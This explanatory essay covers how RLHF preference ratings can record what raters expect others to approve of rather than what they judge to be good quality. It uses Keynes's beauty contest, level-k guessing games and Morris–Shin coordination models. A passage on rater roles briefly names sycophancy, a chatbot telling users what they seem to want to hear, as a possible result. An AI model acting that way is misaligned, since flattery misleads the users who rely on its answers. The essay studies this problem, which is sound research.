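# Preference data that records predicted approval instead of judged quality

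## What a rating can record

Companies train AI chatbots partly on people's opinions of the chatbots' answers. A person reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one. Engineers collect many thousands of these choices and adjust the chatbot to produce more answers like the ones people chose. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The person who chooses, or an AI model that chooses in a person's place, is called the rater (many papers say annotator or labeler). The records of raters' choices are called preference data.

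RLHF only works as intended if a rating records what the rater thinks of the answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lists the assumptions behind standard practice: that each rater has a preference, that the rating task captures it, and that pooling many raters brings out the true signal. Researchers have debated the pooling at length, but they have done much less work on whether the task captures the preference at all. It can fail to do so when a rater who has a sound opinion of the answers instead reports a guess about what other people will like.

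Take a pair of answers from Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on RLHF. The request is to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. One answer credits Rayleigh scattering: air molecules scatter the short blue wavelengths of sunlight more than the longer ones. The other puts it down to light interacting with the atmosphere "and stuff". Nobody has to think hard about that pair. But suppose a confident, nicely written answer replaces the vague one, and explains that the sky reflects the blue of the oceans. That is false, and plenty of people believe it. A rater choosing between the scattering answer and the ocean answer could now be answering any of these questions:

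- Which answer is better?
- Which answer will most raters choose?
- Which answer will the person checking my work choose?

Once the ocean answer replaces the vague one, the rater's choice depends on which question they have in mind. A rater who knows the physics and reports it picks scattering. The same rater picks the ocean if they want to match colleagues who probably believe that story. A rater who wants to please a supervisor picks whatever the supervisor seems likely to believe, which might be right by luck.

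A rating can record an answer's merits or its predicted approval. The merits are the qualities the rating should measure, such as correctness or usefulness, as a careful judge would assess them. Predicted approval is how the rater expects someone else, such as the crowd, a supervisor or a user, to judge the answer.

### From choices to scores

Raters usually either choose between two answers or mark their preference on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". According to Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a book on RLHF, some early projects used eight-step scales, but engineers still reduced the result to which answer won. An answer can win even when both are wrong, so winning doesn't show that an answer is good.

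Engineers then train a reward model on the raters' choices. This second AI model takes a request and an answer and gives the answer a numerical score. It can score far more answers than raters could read, so engineers usually train the chatbot using its scores rather than the raters' own judgments.

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It gives every item a positive strength p, and the chance that a judge prefers A to B is A's share of the combined strength, p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). An answer three times as strong as its rival wins three times in four. Writing each strength as e raised to the power of a score r, and dividing through, gives the form that engineers use:

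P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

If the scores are equal, A wins half the time. If A is one point ahead, it wins 73% of the time, and if it is two points ahead, 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. This penalty is about 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by two points and about 2.13 when it trails by two, so the model learns mostly from the pairs it ranks wrongly. Lambert calls the formula "a useful approximation".

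The fitting works the same way whether r measures quality or something else. Suppose 73 raters in 100 choose the ocean answer. They may have judged quality but got the physics wrong, so that the ocean answer seems one point better to them. They may all know the physics but expect their colleagues to fall for the ocean story, which puts it one point ahead in expected popularity. Or they may be thinking of a supervisor who likes confident prose. Bradley-Terry fits each of these cases exactly, with the same one-point gap and the same penalty. In every case, training on the result pushes the chatbot towards the ocean answer.

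A mixture of judged quality and predicted approval fits the data just as well. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, writes a rater's log odds as η + βΔ. The log odds are the logarithm of the chance that A wins divided by the chance that B wins, which in Bradley-Terry is the score gap. Δ is the gap in merits that a careful judge would find, β measures how strongly that gap affects the rater's choice, and η covers everything else that influences it. If η is itself a difference between two scores, b(A) − b(B), then a reward model with r = β × merits + b reproduces the choices perfectly. Xing has in mind influences such as a liking for familiar formats, but predicted approval has the same algebraic form whenever each answer has its own expected popularity. If the scattering answer is one point better on the merits and the ocean answer is two points ahead in expected approval,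 a rater who adds the two up will choose the ocean answer 73% of the time, the same as in the earlier data.

Xing also proves a stronger result, that for any set of merits, some set of tilts reproduces the observed choices exactly. A bigger reward model or more choices of the same kind therefore cannot recover the merits unless something outside the data restricts the tilts. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) reach a compatible conclusion, starting from the data, in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* They show that a set of comparisons contains the probability of each choice, "independent of how it was generated". When the Bradley-Terry model has the right form, fitting it is guaranteed to recover those probabilities, which predict the choices but don't reveal the reasons for them.

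A poor fit to the Bradley-Terry model is little help in telling whether voters judged quality or predicted approval. The model cannot represent cycles, in which A tends to beat B, B beats C, and C beats A. Xing looked for cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two AI models, and found that they made up 4.2% of the variation in log odds, where sampling noise alone would produce about 2.5%. That is enough to reject any single score as a full account of the votes, though using one reduced accuracy very little. But cycles can come from pooling different voters and requests, and raters who all predict the same crowd need not produce any.

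Changing the conditions under which people rate does help. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* describes three such changes: rewording the question, training people to follow a particular rule of choice, and showing them information that raters normally lack. All three significantly affected the preferences people gave, though none aimed to alter what people valued. The question, instructions, information and payment together make up the elicitation design. Readers can't fully interpret preference data without knowing this design, and outsiders rarely know it. As of 2026, Lambert writes, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

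### Keynes's contest and the guessing game

Economists have long studied this kind of second-guessing. The standard reference is a passage in Keynes's *The general theory of employment, interest and money* (1936), which compares professional investment to a newspaper competition. Readers had to pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize went to the reader whose picks came closest to the average preferences of all the competitors. A competitor who wants to win therefore uses his own taste only as a clue to other people's.

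At the first degree of guessing Keynes describes, a competitor picks the faces he finds prettiest. At the second, he picks those that average opinion finds prettiest. But the other competitors are also trying to win, so at the third he is "anticipating what average opinion expects the average opinion to be". Keynes believed that some people practise the fourth, fifth and higher degrees. Economists now use "beauty contest" for any situation that rewards people for matching what others choose, whatever they themselves judge best.

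Keynes anticipated the objection that a skilled investor could ignore the crowd and profit from being right. He replied that such investors exist, and that it matters a great deal whether they predominate, but that their work is harder and riskier than guessing what the crowd will do. They also attract the most criticism where committees or boards manage the money. Keynes wrote that "worldly wisdom teaches" that it is better "to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". This argument fits the rater with a supervisor better than the example of the photographs does. Checking a claim about light scattering takes time, and a rater who correctly disagrees with the checker may have to defend the choice.

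A competitor's picks in the newspaper contest do not show how many degrees of guessing went into them. A related game does show this, and Nagel (1995) used it in *Unraveling in Guessing Games* to measure how far ahead people think. Each player simultaneously names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins a fixed prize, which is split if there is a tie.

A player who does not think about the others names a number at random, or one that happens to stand out, and the average of such guesses is about 50. A player who expects everyone else to do this should name two-thirds of 50, about 33. A player who expects the others to have worked that out should name two-thirds of 33, or 22. The next steps give about 15 and then 10, and a player who takes n steps names 50 × (2/3)^n. This is level-k reasoning, a model in which people think a small, fixed number of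 steps ahead about what others will do. A level-0 player does not think strategically, and a player at each higher level responds to the level just below.

If everyone continued this reasoning without limit, all the guesses would fall to 0. That is the game's only equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing theirs alone. If the highest guess were above 0, two-thirds of the average would be below it, so whoever made that guess would do better to go lower. Real players seldom reach 0 on a first try, and few of Nagel's players went beyond two steps of reasoning.

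If the multiplier is one instead of two-thirds, the winner is whoever comes closest to the average itself. Nagel points out that this is Keynes's contest, and that a player's guess no longer shows how many steps of reasoning led to it. The best reply to an average of 50 is 50, and the best reply to that is 50 again. Any number is an equilibrium if everyone names it.

Ratings are much closer to this version. If raters who do not think about their colleagues tend to choose the longer answer, a level-1 rater who wants to match them will choose it too, and so will a level-2 rater who expects colleagues to be matching. In the data, all three look like raters who prefer long answers. The depth of their reasoning hardly matters compared with the starting point, which is the feature that everyone expects everyone else to favor. That feature need not have anything to do with the merits of the answer.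 How strongly it influences ratings depends on how much raters gain from agreeing and how much they learn from reading the answers themselves.

### Bias, inattention and honest disagreement

A rater can also pick the ocean answer because they believe it, without considering what anyone else would think. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the ordinary sources of error in preference data, such as longer answers looking more helpful and raters preferring fluent wrong answers. With these biases, the rater is trying to say which answer is better but gets it wrong.

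A rater who honestly believed the ocean explanation will switch to scattering after reading a physics book in private, but one who was trying to match colleagues' ratings has no reason to switch, since the colleagues have not seen the book. Fact-checking and expert raters, the textbook's remedies for fluent errors, are therefore only a partial answer to predicted approval, because an expert may still be guessing what non-experts will like.

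Inattention is a milder case. Xing separates pairs that are hard because the answers are about equally good from pairs that are hard because the difference is large but takes work to find. Both can produce a split close to 50–50, which a Bradley-Terry model represents as a small gap in quality. Uneven attention can also produce a wrong ranking even when the majority picks the better answer in every pair. In Xing's example, A is better than B and B is better than C. Raters see the difference between B and C clearly but barely notice that A is better than either. B's large margin over C raises its score above A's, so the reward model ranks the second-best answer first. The raters in this example aren't predicting approval, but predicted approval probably does most of its damage on the same kind of pair, where the difference is hidden. When the better answer is obvious to everyone, raters choose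 it whether they are judging quality or guessing what others will choose.

Raters can also honestly disagree. One wants a detailed answer, another finds it long-winded, and both are reporting what they think. Some of this disagreement comes from reading the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that "helpful" means informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another, and actionable to a third. They separate this from cases where the rater has no real opinion and answers only because the task requires it, and they propose to find those cases by checking whether people respond the same way to equivalent questions. In two public datasets, leaving out the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

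Consistency checks are a poor way to detect raters who predict approval instead of judging quality. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that someone who consistently reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass such checks while answering a different question from the one intended. A rater who consistently picks what they expect the majority to like should pass too. Agreement between raters is no more reliable as a sign of quality, because raters who all guess what the majority will like may agree more than raters who each read the answers carefully.

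Statistical methods can detect signs of hidden influences on raters' choices. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) estimates a spread of possible values for each answer instead of a single score, and tests this on a dataset that pooled raters working to two different objectives. A wide spread suggests a hidden influence but does not show what it is. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that when there are different types of raters, researchers cannot identify the types from choices between two answers and need rankings of three or more. Even with such rankings, a cluster of raters who favor confident answers could be people who like confidence or people who expect others to like it.

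A rating can also reflect the rater's beliefs about what the AI system can do, and this influence is easy to confuse with predicted approval. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) considers raters who judge an action by these beliefs. Such a rater might prefer a longer route to a shorter one because they expect the trained system to go wrong on the shorter one. The rater is predicting the system's behavior rather than someone's approval, and that prediction can be part of judging the action's merits.

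### When predicting others is the job

Sometimes a rater should predict what someone else would say. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) sorts the cases by why developers should care about a rater's answer.

Designers may use raters to extend their own judgment to cases they have no time to look at. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they chose raters partly for agreeing with them, with a soft cutoff at 75% agreement. Raters in this role are supposed to predict what the designers would approve of, so a fitting question is "Which best fits company policy?" If the designers think a rating is wrong, they can overrule it.

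Raters may instead supply independent evidence. If the evidence concerns a fact, such as whether a model gave the right dose of a medicine, raters should use what they know, and a forecast of what others will say is less useful than their own judgment. If it concerns what a community thinks, such as whether a song lyric is offensive, it is sensible to ask, "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" Another method, which Coyne treats as the default, is to recruit a representative group and collect each member's own view. The two methods should not be combined. If 30% of people find a lyric offensive but every member of a representative group reports the majority view instead of their own, the records will show that nobody finds it offensive.

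Coyne's remaining possibility is that raters have some authority of their own. A randomly chosen, representative group can act as a small legislature on questions that reasonable people will keep disagreeing about, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance on a political controversy. The members' answers count because of who they are, so a member who votes the way they expect the others to vote no longer represents anyone.

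Designers can want things that depend on the merits of an output. InstructGPT's raters, for example, had instructions to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". If the researchers wanted truthful answers, a rater serves them best by finding out what is true, even where a researcher skimming the same pair would have missed the error. Coyne allows for this, saying that when designers' preferences point to an outside standard, they should choose raters for their ability to track that standard. So a rater can reasonably try to predict what the designers would want after careful thought, though it is easier to slip into predicting what they would choose at a glance.

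Even a well-worded question can fail because of how raters' work is checked. Comparing raters' answers with the designers' own answer key makes sense if the raters' job is to apply the designers' judgment to more cases. Coyne argues that if raters are supposed to represent a population, the process should include neither an answer key nor a measure of agreement between raters. If a project asks people for their own view and then drops anyone whose answers differ from the key, those who stay have a reason to predict the key.

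Most instructions in the RLHF literature do not make the rater's role clear. A rater asked to ensure that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" could apply company policy, personal judgment or community standards, and the resulting data probably mixes all three. Coyne thinks this may partly explain why raters so often disagree. Coyne leaves open whether it also contributes to sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, and asks for experiments on instructions and interviews with raters.

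## How much a wish to agree should distort ratings

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, turned Keynes's contest into a model that quantifies how much other people's opinions influence each player. They were thinking of traders, who want to value an asset correctly but also to anticipate other traders, and of central banks, whose announcements every trader hears. The same mathematics applies to raters who want to score an answer correctly but also to match their colleagues' scores. Cornand and Heinemann (2010), in *Measuring Agents’ Reaction to Private and Public Information*, reduced the model to two players, which makes it easier to follow.

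Two raters score the same answer. Its true quality is θ, which neither of them knows. A rater who gives the rating a, while the other gives a′, loses

(1 − r)(a − θ)² + r(a − a′)².

The first term is the penalty for being wrong, and the second is the penalty for disagreeing. The matching weight r, between 0 and 1, is the share of the incentive that comes from agreement; the rest comes from accuracy.

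Each rater has two pieces of evidence. The private reading, x, is what the rater alone learns by examining the answer. The shared cue, y, is a feature both raters see and know the other sees, such as length or a confident tone, converted to the same scale. Both x and y equal the true quality plus a random error. The errors are independent and equally large on average, and the raters know nothing else about the answer. The cue can also be an expectation both raters held beforehand, such as the belief that a well-regarded chatbot usually answers well. The version of the model in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) uses a shared expectation instead of a visible cue.

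### The best reply

To find the rating with the smallest expected loss, set the derivative of the loss to zero. The result is

a = (1 − r) × (expected quality) + r × (expected rating by the other).

Expected quality is (x + y)/2, because the two pieces of evidence are equally precise. The other rater's score takes one more step. Suppose the other rater puts a weight w on their own private reading and 1 − w on the cue. The first rater can't see that reading, but the best guess of it is the same as the best guess of the quality, (x + y)/2. The expected rating is therefore w(x + y)/2 + (1 − w)y. Substituting this into the best reply and collecting the terms in x gives the weight that the first rater should put on their own reading:

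(1 − r + rw)/2.

In equilibrium both raters use the same weight, so w = (1 − r + rw)/2, which gives

w = (1 − r)/(2 − r).

That is 0.50 at r = 0, 0.43 at r = 0.25 and 0.33 at r = 0.5, and it tends to 0 as r approaches 1.

In the ocean example, the rater examines the answer and puts it at 4 out of 10, but its confident prose suggests an 8. With no wish to agree (r = 0), the rater gives it a 6. This rating is honest because, in the model, good prose is evidence of quality, as strong as the rater's own reading. At r = 0.5 the rating rises to 6.67, and as r approaches 1 it approaches 8.

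The rating rises because the rater considers what the colleague believes, including what the colleague believes about the rater. The rater thinks the quality is 6 and so expects the colleague's private reading to be about 6. But the colleague also sees the 8, so the rater expects the colleague to settle on 7. By the same reasoning, the rater expects the colleague to expect the rater to think 7.5. Each further step closes half of the remaining distance to 8. The equilibrium rating at r = 0.5 is a weighted average of these beliefs, with half the weight on 6, a quarter on 7, an eighth on 7.5 and so on, which comes to 6.67. Morris and Shin prove that such beliefs about beliefs always converge on the public signal, however good the private signals are.

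Morris and Shin also solve the model for signals of unequal precision, where precision is one divided by the variance of the error. The rater weights the private reading as if its precision were 1 − r times the true value. If a careful rater's reading is nine times as precise as the public cue, it should get 90% of the weight. It does when r = 0, but it gets only 47% when r = 0.9. The model doesn't assume that anyone is lazy or biased, and Morris and Shin stress that the overreaction to public information doesn't require irrationality.

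### Raters who think only one step ahead

The equilibrium assumes that raters follow this chain of beliefs to the end. A rater might instead assume that the colleague simply reports an honest best estimate, which means w = 1/2. Putting that into the best reply gives a weight on the private reading of

1/2 − r/4.

At r = 0.5 this is 0.375, and the ocean answer gets 6.5. A rater who expects the colleague to reason this way gives it about 6.63, and one more step of this reasoning gives 6.66. So at this matching weight, the first step produces three quarters of the distortion. At r = 1 it produces half, moving the rating from 6 to 7 when the equilibrium is 8.

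Papers number these steps differently. Cornand and Heinemann use "level 1" for the rater who ignores the other person and "level 2" for the one-step rater. Shapiro, Shi and Zillante (2009), in *Robustness of Level-k Reasoning in Generalized Beauty Contest Games*, call the one-step rater "L1". Their "L0" picks at random between the two signals, which on average equals an honest estimate. They prove that a rater who stops after any finite number of steps gives the cue less weight than it has in equilibrium. The equilibrium is therefore an upper limit on the distortion for a given r, provided the reasoning starts from honest estimates. In laboratory games, players have tended to stay closer to the one-step weight than to the equilibrium weight.

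The one-step formula also fits a fully rational rater who has to match a checker instead of a colleague, if the checker is only trying to be right. The checker averages a private reading with the cue, so the rater's best reply is again 1/2 − r/4. This arrangement is common; *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats monitoring by experts as the main form of quality control in preference annotation today. If the checker examines answers so carefully that the cue has no influence, the rater's best guess of the checker's score is the best guess of the quality. The distortion is then zero at every value of r, however strong the incentive to agree. The incentive distorts ratings when raters expect the person they must match to be swayed by the cue.

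### What averaging removes

In the model, it is only partly true that pooling raters brings out the true signal. Ghafouri and colleagues find that standard practice rests on that assumption.

Suppose the ocean answer deserves a 4. Three raters get private readings of 2, 4 and 6, and all of them see a cue of 8. At r = 0 they give it 5, 6 and 7, which average 6, two points too high. At r = 0.5 they give it 6, 6.67 and 7.33, which average 2.67 points too high. Because these scores are closer together, someone who saw only the scores would probably trust the second set more.

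The same thing happens with any number of raters. Each rating contains a share w of that rater's private error and a share 1 − w of the cue's error. The private errors differ from rater to rater, so they cancel in the average. The cue's error is the same for everyone and stays. With n raters, and with the variance of each error set to 1, the expected squared error of the average is

w²/n + (1 − w)².

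More raters shrink only the first term. The table gives the equilibrium values.

| Matching weight r | Weight on private reading | Rating when x = 4 and y = 8 | Share of the cue's error left in the average | Variance between raters, compared with r = 0 | Squared error of a very large group's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 6.00 | 0.50 | 100% | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.43 | 6.29 | 0.57 | 73% | 0.33 |
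| 0.5 | 0.33 | 6.67 | 0.67 | 44% | 0.44 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 7.20 | 0.80 | 16% | 0.64 |
| close to 1 | close to 0 | close to 8 | close to 1 | close to 0% | close to 1 |

Raising r from 0 to 0.5 cuts the variance between raters to 44% of its original value but increases the squared error of the pooled rating by 78%. At r = 0.5, going from ten raters to a thousand reduces the squared error only from 0.456 to 0.445.

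Checking raters one at a time would mostly miss the problem. A wish to agree raises a single rater's expected squared error by only 11%, from 0.50 to 0.56, because a rater who relies on the cue also puts less of their private error into their score. That reduction helps little when engineers train a reward model on many raters' scores, since pooling would have removed most of the private error anyway.

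Agreement can also rise because ratings have become more accurate. If raters with r = 0 start reading more carefully, so that their private readings become four times as precise, the variance between their ratings falls to 64% of its previous value, and the squared error of a large group's average falls from 0.25 to 0.04. An agreement statistic alone can't distinguish this case from one in which raters started copying the cue.

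Even honest best estimates are not ideal for pooling. Morris and Shin consider a principal who cares only about the average action. With n raters and equally precise signals, the best weight on the private reading is then n/(n + 1). For ten raters that is 0.91, which gives a squared error of 0.09, compared with 0.275 from ten honest estimates. The person collecting the ratings would prefer raters to report what they found in the answer and leave out the cue, which anyone can add once at the end.

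Morris and Shin used this model to show that better public information can make people's decisions worse. The economist Lars Svensson objected that this requires implausible numbers. His objection has force because making the cue slightly more precise hurts individual accuracy only if r is above 0.5 and the private reading is at least eight times as precise as the cue. Morris, Shin and Tong accept Svensson's conclusions in their 2006 reply, *Social Value of Public Information*. They add that a cue is worse than none only when its precision is below 2r − 1 times that of the private reading. At r = 0.9 that means below 80%, so an equally precise cue still helps.

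But that exchange is only about individual accuracy. Without a cue, every rater would report x and the errors would cancel completely. In the equal-precision model, removing the cue improves the average with more than three honest raters, or more than two at r = 0.5. A company can hide other raters' scores and the chatbot's name, but it can't remove an answer's length.

The cancelling depends on private errors being independent, which Morris and Shin call a simplification. Two people who believe the ocean story can read the answer separately and make the same mistake. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Web Appendix for “Social Value of Public Information”*, work out what two people should do with evidence of this intermediate kind. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, each treats the evidence as if its precision were multiplied by

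(1 − r)/(1 − rρ).

At r = 0.5, the multiplier is 0.5 for evidence on which people err independently, 0.67 when ρ is 0.5, and 0.83 when ρ is 0.8. Fully shared evidence keeps its full weight. A wish to agree therefore increases the relative weight of evidence that misleads everyone in the same way, so a popular misconception distorts ratings much as a visible cue does.

### When only agreement counts

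At r = 1, the raters can settle on any rule, as players can in the guessing game with a multiplier of one. Both can give y, y + 1 or 10 − y, or both can give every answer a 7. Cornand and Heinemann note that any rule based on the cue is an equilibrium as long as both people follow it.

Raters who want to agree can coordinate on a cue that carries no information about quality, which economists call a sunspot. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) gives the example of students grading one another's essays. The students can see an essay's length, formatting and number of grammatical slips at a glance, and they can use these features to agree on a grade even if the features are uninformative about quality.

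In theory, any r below 1 rules this out, because the model then has a single equilibrium, in which raters ignore a worthless cue. This protection is weak when r is high. Raters give a cue half of the weight once the ratio of its precision to that of the private reading reaches 1 − r. At r = 0.9, they give a cue that is a tenth as precise as the reading the same weight as the reading, while an accurate estimate would give the cue 9% of the weight.

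Bad conventions also fade slowly. Suppose raters habitually rate long answers one point higher than the evidence justifies. A rater who expects this from colleagues should add r points, a rater who expects colleagues to reason this way should add r² points, and so on. At r = 0.5 the added amount halves with each step of reasoning, but at r = 0.95 it takes 14 steps to halve. Few of Nagel's players went beyond two steps, so when r is high, the habit could last among real people even though it isn't an equilibrium.

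### Unknown and unequal incentives

As Boun My, Cornand and Dos Santos Ferreira (2021) point out in *Public information and the concern for coordination*, the model takes r as given. It also assumes that everyone knows r, but raters seldom know exactly how large the penalty for disagreeing will be. Uncertainty about one's own r makes little difference, because the loss is linear in r and a rater can use its expected value. Uncertainty about other people matters more. At r = 0.5, a rater who thinks the colleague is honest rates the ocean answer 6.5, while one who thinks the colleague just follows the cue rates it 7.

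The ratings alone are therefore not enough to determine r. A weight of 0.25 on the private reading is the equilibrium at r = 2/3. A one-step rater would also choose that weight at r = 1, as would a rater at r = 0.5 who believes that everyone else copies the cue. Measuring r requires knowing what raters gain from agreement and what they believe about one another.

Raters' incentives can also differ. In *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information*, Murayama (2025) models people who each care about matching particular others. In one example, Bob and Carol want to match each other, and Ann, who is new to the team, wants to match Bob. If Ann's matching weight is 0.5, Bob's and Carol's are 0.8, and the two signals are equally precise, Bob puts 83% of his weight on the cue and Ann puts 71% on it. If Bob wanted only to be right, Ann would put 62.5% on it, even though her own incentives would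 be the same. A few people who care a great deal about agreeing can therefore lead others who care less to rely more on the cue, especially if many others are trying to match them. A senior reviewer on an annotation team could easily be in that position.

### When reading takes effort

So far we have assumed that raters get their private readings without effort. In practice, checking an answer takes time, while noticing its length takes none. Morris and Shin observe that people have less reason to acquire private information when they put less weight on it.

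The two-rater model gives the size of this effect. A rater who skips the reading should give the answer a rating of y, while one who reads it should give wx + (1 − w)y. Because the loss is quadratic, the expected benefit of reading equals the average squared distance between these two ratings, which is 2w² when each error has variance 1. This benefit falls by more than half, from 0.50 to 0.22, when the share of the incentive that rewards agreement rises from r = 0 to r = 0.5.

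If the colleague has stopped reading and follows the cue, the benefit at r = 0.5 drops to 0.125. Suppose the effort of reading amounts to 0.15 in the same units. Then a rater should read only if the colleague does. Both reading and neither reading are stable, so two teams with the same pay and instructions could produce very different data. Gao and colleagues study a starker case, where reading takes effort and the effortless cue has nothing to do with quality. If nobody else's report depends on a careful reading, a rater paid by comparison with others gains nothing from reading carefully. Scoring rules that reward more than agreement are meant to change this.

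### Choosing between two answers

Most preference data records which of two answers won, so a rater's choice can't shift slightly, as a score can from 6 to 6.67. Morris and Shin's appendix also covers a case in which quality and both signals are either 0 or 1, but people can still choose any number in between. Their choices move gradually towards the public signal as r rises, much as before. But when the choice itself must be one or the other, raters can switch abruptly from one pattern of choices to another.

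Suppose a rater gets 1 − r for choosing the better answer and r for matching a colleague. Suppose also that the more confident answer in a pair is better 60% of the time, that a rater's private reading picks the better answer 80% of the time, and that the errors are independent. Here the confident tone favors the ocean answer, and the rater's reading favors scattering. Combining the two, the rater gives scattering a 73% chance of being the better answer.

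If colleagues report their own readings, each has a 64% chance of choosing scattering, so choosing it is best for both accuracy and agreement, whatever r is. If colleagues follow the tone, they will all choose the ocean answer. Choosing scattering then raises the chance of being right by 45 percentage points but gives up a guaranteed match, so it is worth doing only when r is below about 0.31. Above that, both habits are equilibria. At r = 0.5, for example, a rater does best by following whichever habit the rest of the group has.

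For pairs like this one, two honest readers agree 68% of the time, each is right 80% of the time, and the majority of a large group is almost always right. Raters who follow the tone agree every time, but over many pairs they are right only 60% of the time. Following the tone is easier to sustain when it is a more reliable cue. If the confident answer is better 70% of the time instead of 60%, the threshold for r falls from 0.31 to 0.21. This is consistent with a pattern that *Observing Each Other's Observations in the Electronic Mail Game* (2015) notes in related models, where several equilibria appear once public signals are precise enough relative to private ones. If the cue is more reliable than the reading, even a rater with r = 0 follows it whenever the two conflict, so the choice contains no information about the reading, some of which a numerical rating would have preserved.

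*A Tunable Incentive Mechanism for Binary Aggregation Without Verification* (2026) considers raters with the same two options in a true-or-false task. They can report a private signal, or they can all give the label that seemed more likely beforehand. Its analysis assumes that only a minority of raters do the latter, which may not hold in the example above once r passes the threshold.

A reward model makes the difference larger. When 80% of honest readers choose the scattering answer, the Bradley-Terry formula scores it 1.39 points above the ocean answer. When everyone follows the tone and chooses the ocean answer, no finite gap fits the data perfectly, so training keeps widening the gap in that answer's favor until some other limit stops it.

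## Game experiments on how far people second-guess each other

The formulas above predict different ratings depending on whether people follow the chain of beliefs to its end or stop after one step. Since the 1990s, economists have measured where people stop. They began with guessing games in which players try only to predict each other's guesses. Later games added a true value that players, like raters, also want to get right.

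### How many steps people take

Nagel ran the guessing game in ten sessions of 15 to 18 players. Each group played four rounds, and the winner of a round got 20 German marks, about $13. In the two-thirds version, the first guesses of 67 players averaged 36.7, and nobody guessed 0. Almost half of the guesses were close to 33 or 22, the numbers for one and two steps of reasoning. At most one in ten players reasoned more than two steps ahead.

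Nagel also tried other multipliers, which helps check whether people simply like those numbers. With a multiplier of one half, guesses gathered around 25 and 12.5 instead, which are one and two steps from 50. Many players therefore seem to have been counting steps.

The best guess in the first round of the two-thirds game was about 25, so a player who worked out the equilibrium and named 0 did worse than one who stopped at 22. Guesses fell in later rounds, but not necessarily because players were reasoning more deeply. Two steps, counted from the previous round's average, remained the most common depth throughout. Nagel found that 73% of the changes fitted a simpler rule, in which players adjusted their guesses in the direction that would have served them better in the previous round. Raters who see how their colleagues scored the last batch could drift towards the group in the same way,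 without reasoning much about what those colleagues believe.

Later guessing games gave similar results. Shapiro and colleagues put the usual depth at one to three steps.

### Unable to go further, or unwilling

A player who guesses 33 may be unable to reason any further, or may follow the whole argument but doubt that anyone else does. A rater of the second kind could start relying on shared cues as soon as they learned that their colleagues did. Alaoui and Penta (2017) used a tutorial to separate the two explanations in *Reasoning about Others’ Reasoning*.

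The players were students in Barcelona. Each named a whole number from 11 to 20 and received that many tokens. Naming exactly one less than the opponent earned a bonus of at least 20 tokens, and a tie earned each player a bonus of 10. Someone who ignores the opponent names 20. The best reply to 20 is 19, the best reply to 19 is 18, and so on down to 11, so a player's number shows how many steps of this reasoning they took.

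The students also knew which of two groups they and their opponents belonged to. One group contained math and science students, or people with high scores on a reasoning test. The other contained humanities students, or people with low scores. Judging by their choices, both groups expected the first to reason further.

After several games, Alaoui and Penta taught 80 of the students the full argument for naming 11. These students then played against people who had not had the lesson. If they had been stopping early only because they expected little of their opponents, the lesson should have changed nothing. But against opponents from their own group, the average choice fell by 0.71 in the first group and by 0.85 in the second, so at least some students had been at the limit of their understanding. The largest fall, 1.92, came when the second group played against the first. When the first group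 played against the second, the change was not statistically significant, apparently because those students already understood as much as they thought they needed against these opponents. Practice could explain some of the falls, since everyone had played before the lesson. However, players had received no feedback, and practice alone would not explain why one pairing hardly changed.

Students' choices also depended on their beliefs about their opponents. After the lesson, first-group students still named numbers about one higher against the second group than against their own. Raising the bonus from 20 tokens to 80 led to lower choices. How far someone second-guesses others therefore varies with the opponent and the stakes, so measuring it once, when a company hires a rater, would not be enough.

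### When accuracy also pays

Cornand and Heinemann tested the two-rater model itself with 288 participants in Strasbourg, most of them students. In each round, the computer paired people at random and picked a true value between 50 and 450. Each person saw a private number and a number shared with their partner, both within 10 of the true value. Each person then chose a number and lost points for missing the true value and for differing from their partner, as in the model. After every round, players learned the true value, their partner's choice and their own earnings. Sessions lasted about 90 minutes, and participants earned €24 on average.

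The table gives the average weight players put on their private reading. Where a cell has two observed figures, they cover the first and second halves of the rounds.

| Matching weight r | Weight after one step | Weight in equilibrium | Observed, sessions 1–12 | Observed, sessions 13–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.506 | 0.525 |
| 0.25 | 0.438 | 0.429 | 0.486, then 0.478 | – |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.333 | 0.415, then 0.440 | 0.479, then 0.464 |
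| 1 | 0.250 | close to 0 | 0.332, then 0.226 | 0.198, then 0.176 |

With no reward for agreeing, players gave the two numbers about equal weight, which is correct. A matching weight of r = 0.25 had no detectable effect. At r = 0.5, players leaned towards the shared number, but by less than even the one-step formula predicts. They came no closer to equilibrium over 20 or 30 rounds of feedback.

If raters behaved like this, they would give the ocean answer from the earlier example between 6.1 and 6.3 at r = 0.5, compared with 6 if they rated honestly and 6.67 in equilibrium. The squared error of a very large group's average would be between 0.27 and 0.34, compared with 0.25 for honest ratings and 0.44 for equilibrium ratings. The wish to agree would therefore add at most about half as much error as the theory predicts.

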